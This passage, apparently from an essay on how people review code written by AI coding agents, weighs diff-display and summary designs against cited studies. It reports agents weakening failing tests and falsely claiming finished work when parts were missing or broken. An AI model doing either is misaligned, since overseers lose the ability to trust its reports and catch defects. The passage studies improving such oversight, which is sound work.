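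Showing tests separately from code would make many agents' patches look less daunting, since tests made up much of the extra length that Goel and colleagues found. But reviewers might then skip the tests, where an agent may have repeated a wrong assumption from its code or weakened a failing check.

A tool could also list every removed function at the top of the diff, which would make a function lost in a whole-file rewrite hard to overlook. Sahni and colleagues' maps already colour removed components. But such a list can't show old code that the agent should have deleted but didn't. To catch that, the reviewer needs a plan that names the intended removals.

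These three ideas are design proposals, and none has been tested directly on people reviewing agents' code. In the closest experiment, di Biase and colleagues separated a refactoring from a feature. Reviewers who saw the changes separately raised fewer false alarms but didn't find more defects.

Agent-written summaries are already common, but reviewers have more reason to be wary of them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A summary by the same agent may repeat that claim. Developers in Kumar and colleagues' study seem to have relied less on summaries than on diffs, reading explanations after only 31% of responses that changed code. Several complained that the explanations were too long, and one missed a necessary link because it was surrounded by text.

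A clearer account of what an agent did may not be enough either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new interface for checking an agent's steps. It made people more confident in their decisions but not meaningfully more accurate. The tasks involved answering questions, so the result may not hold for code. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study closer to programming, in which reviewers with AI assistance found a greater number of minor issues but not of serious defects.

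A summary would be safer if a program extracted the facts from the diff, such as which functions were added, changed or removed, and the agent supplied only the reasons. The reviewer could then rely on those facts and concentrate on whether the agent's reasons hold up.

Some reviewers already work mainly from other agents' reports. At the company described in *Who Approved This?* (2026), review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and an engineer checked their findings before approving. The engineer approved two changes on the condition that something else be done first, but the platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes went into the main code with the conditions unmet.
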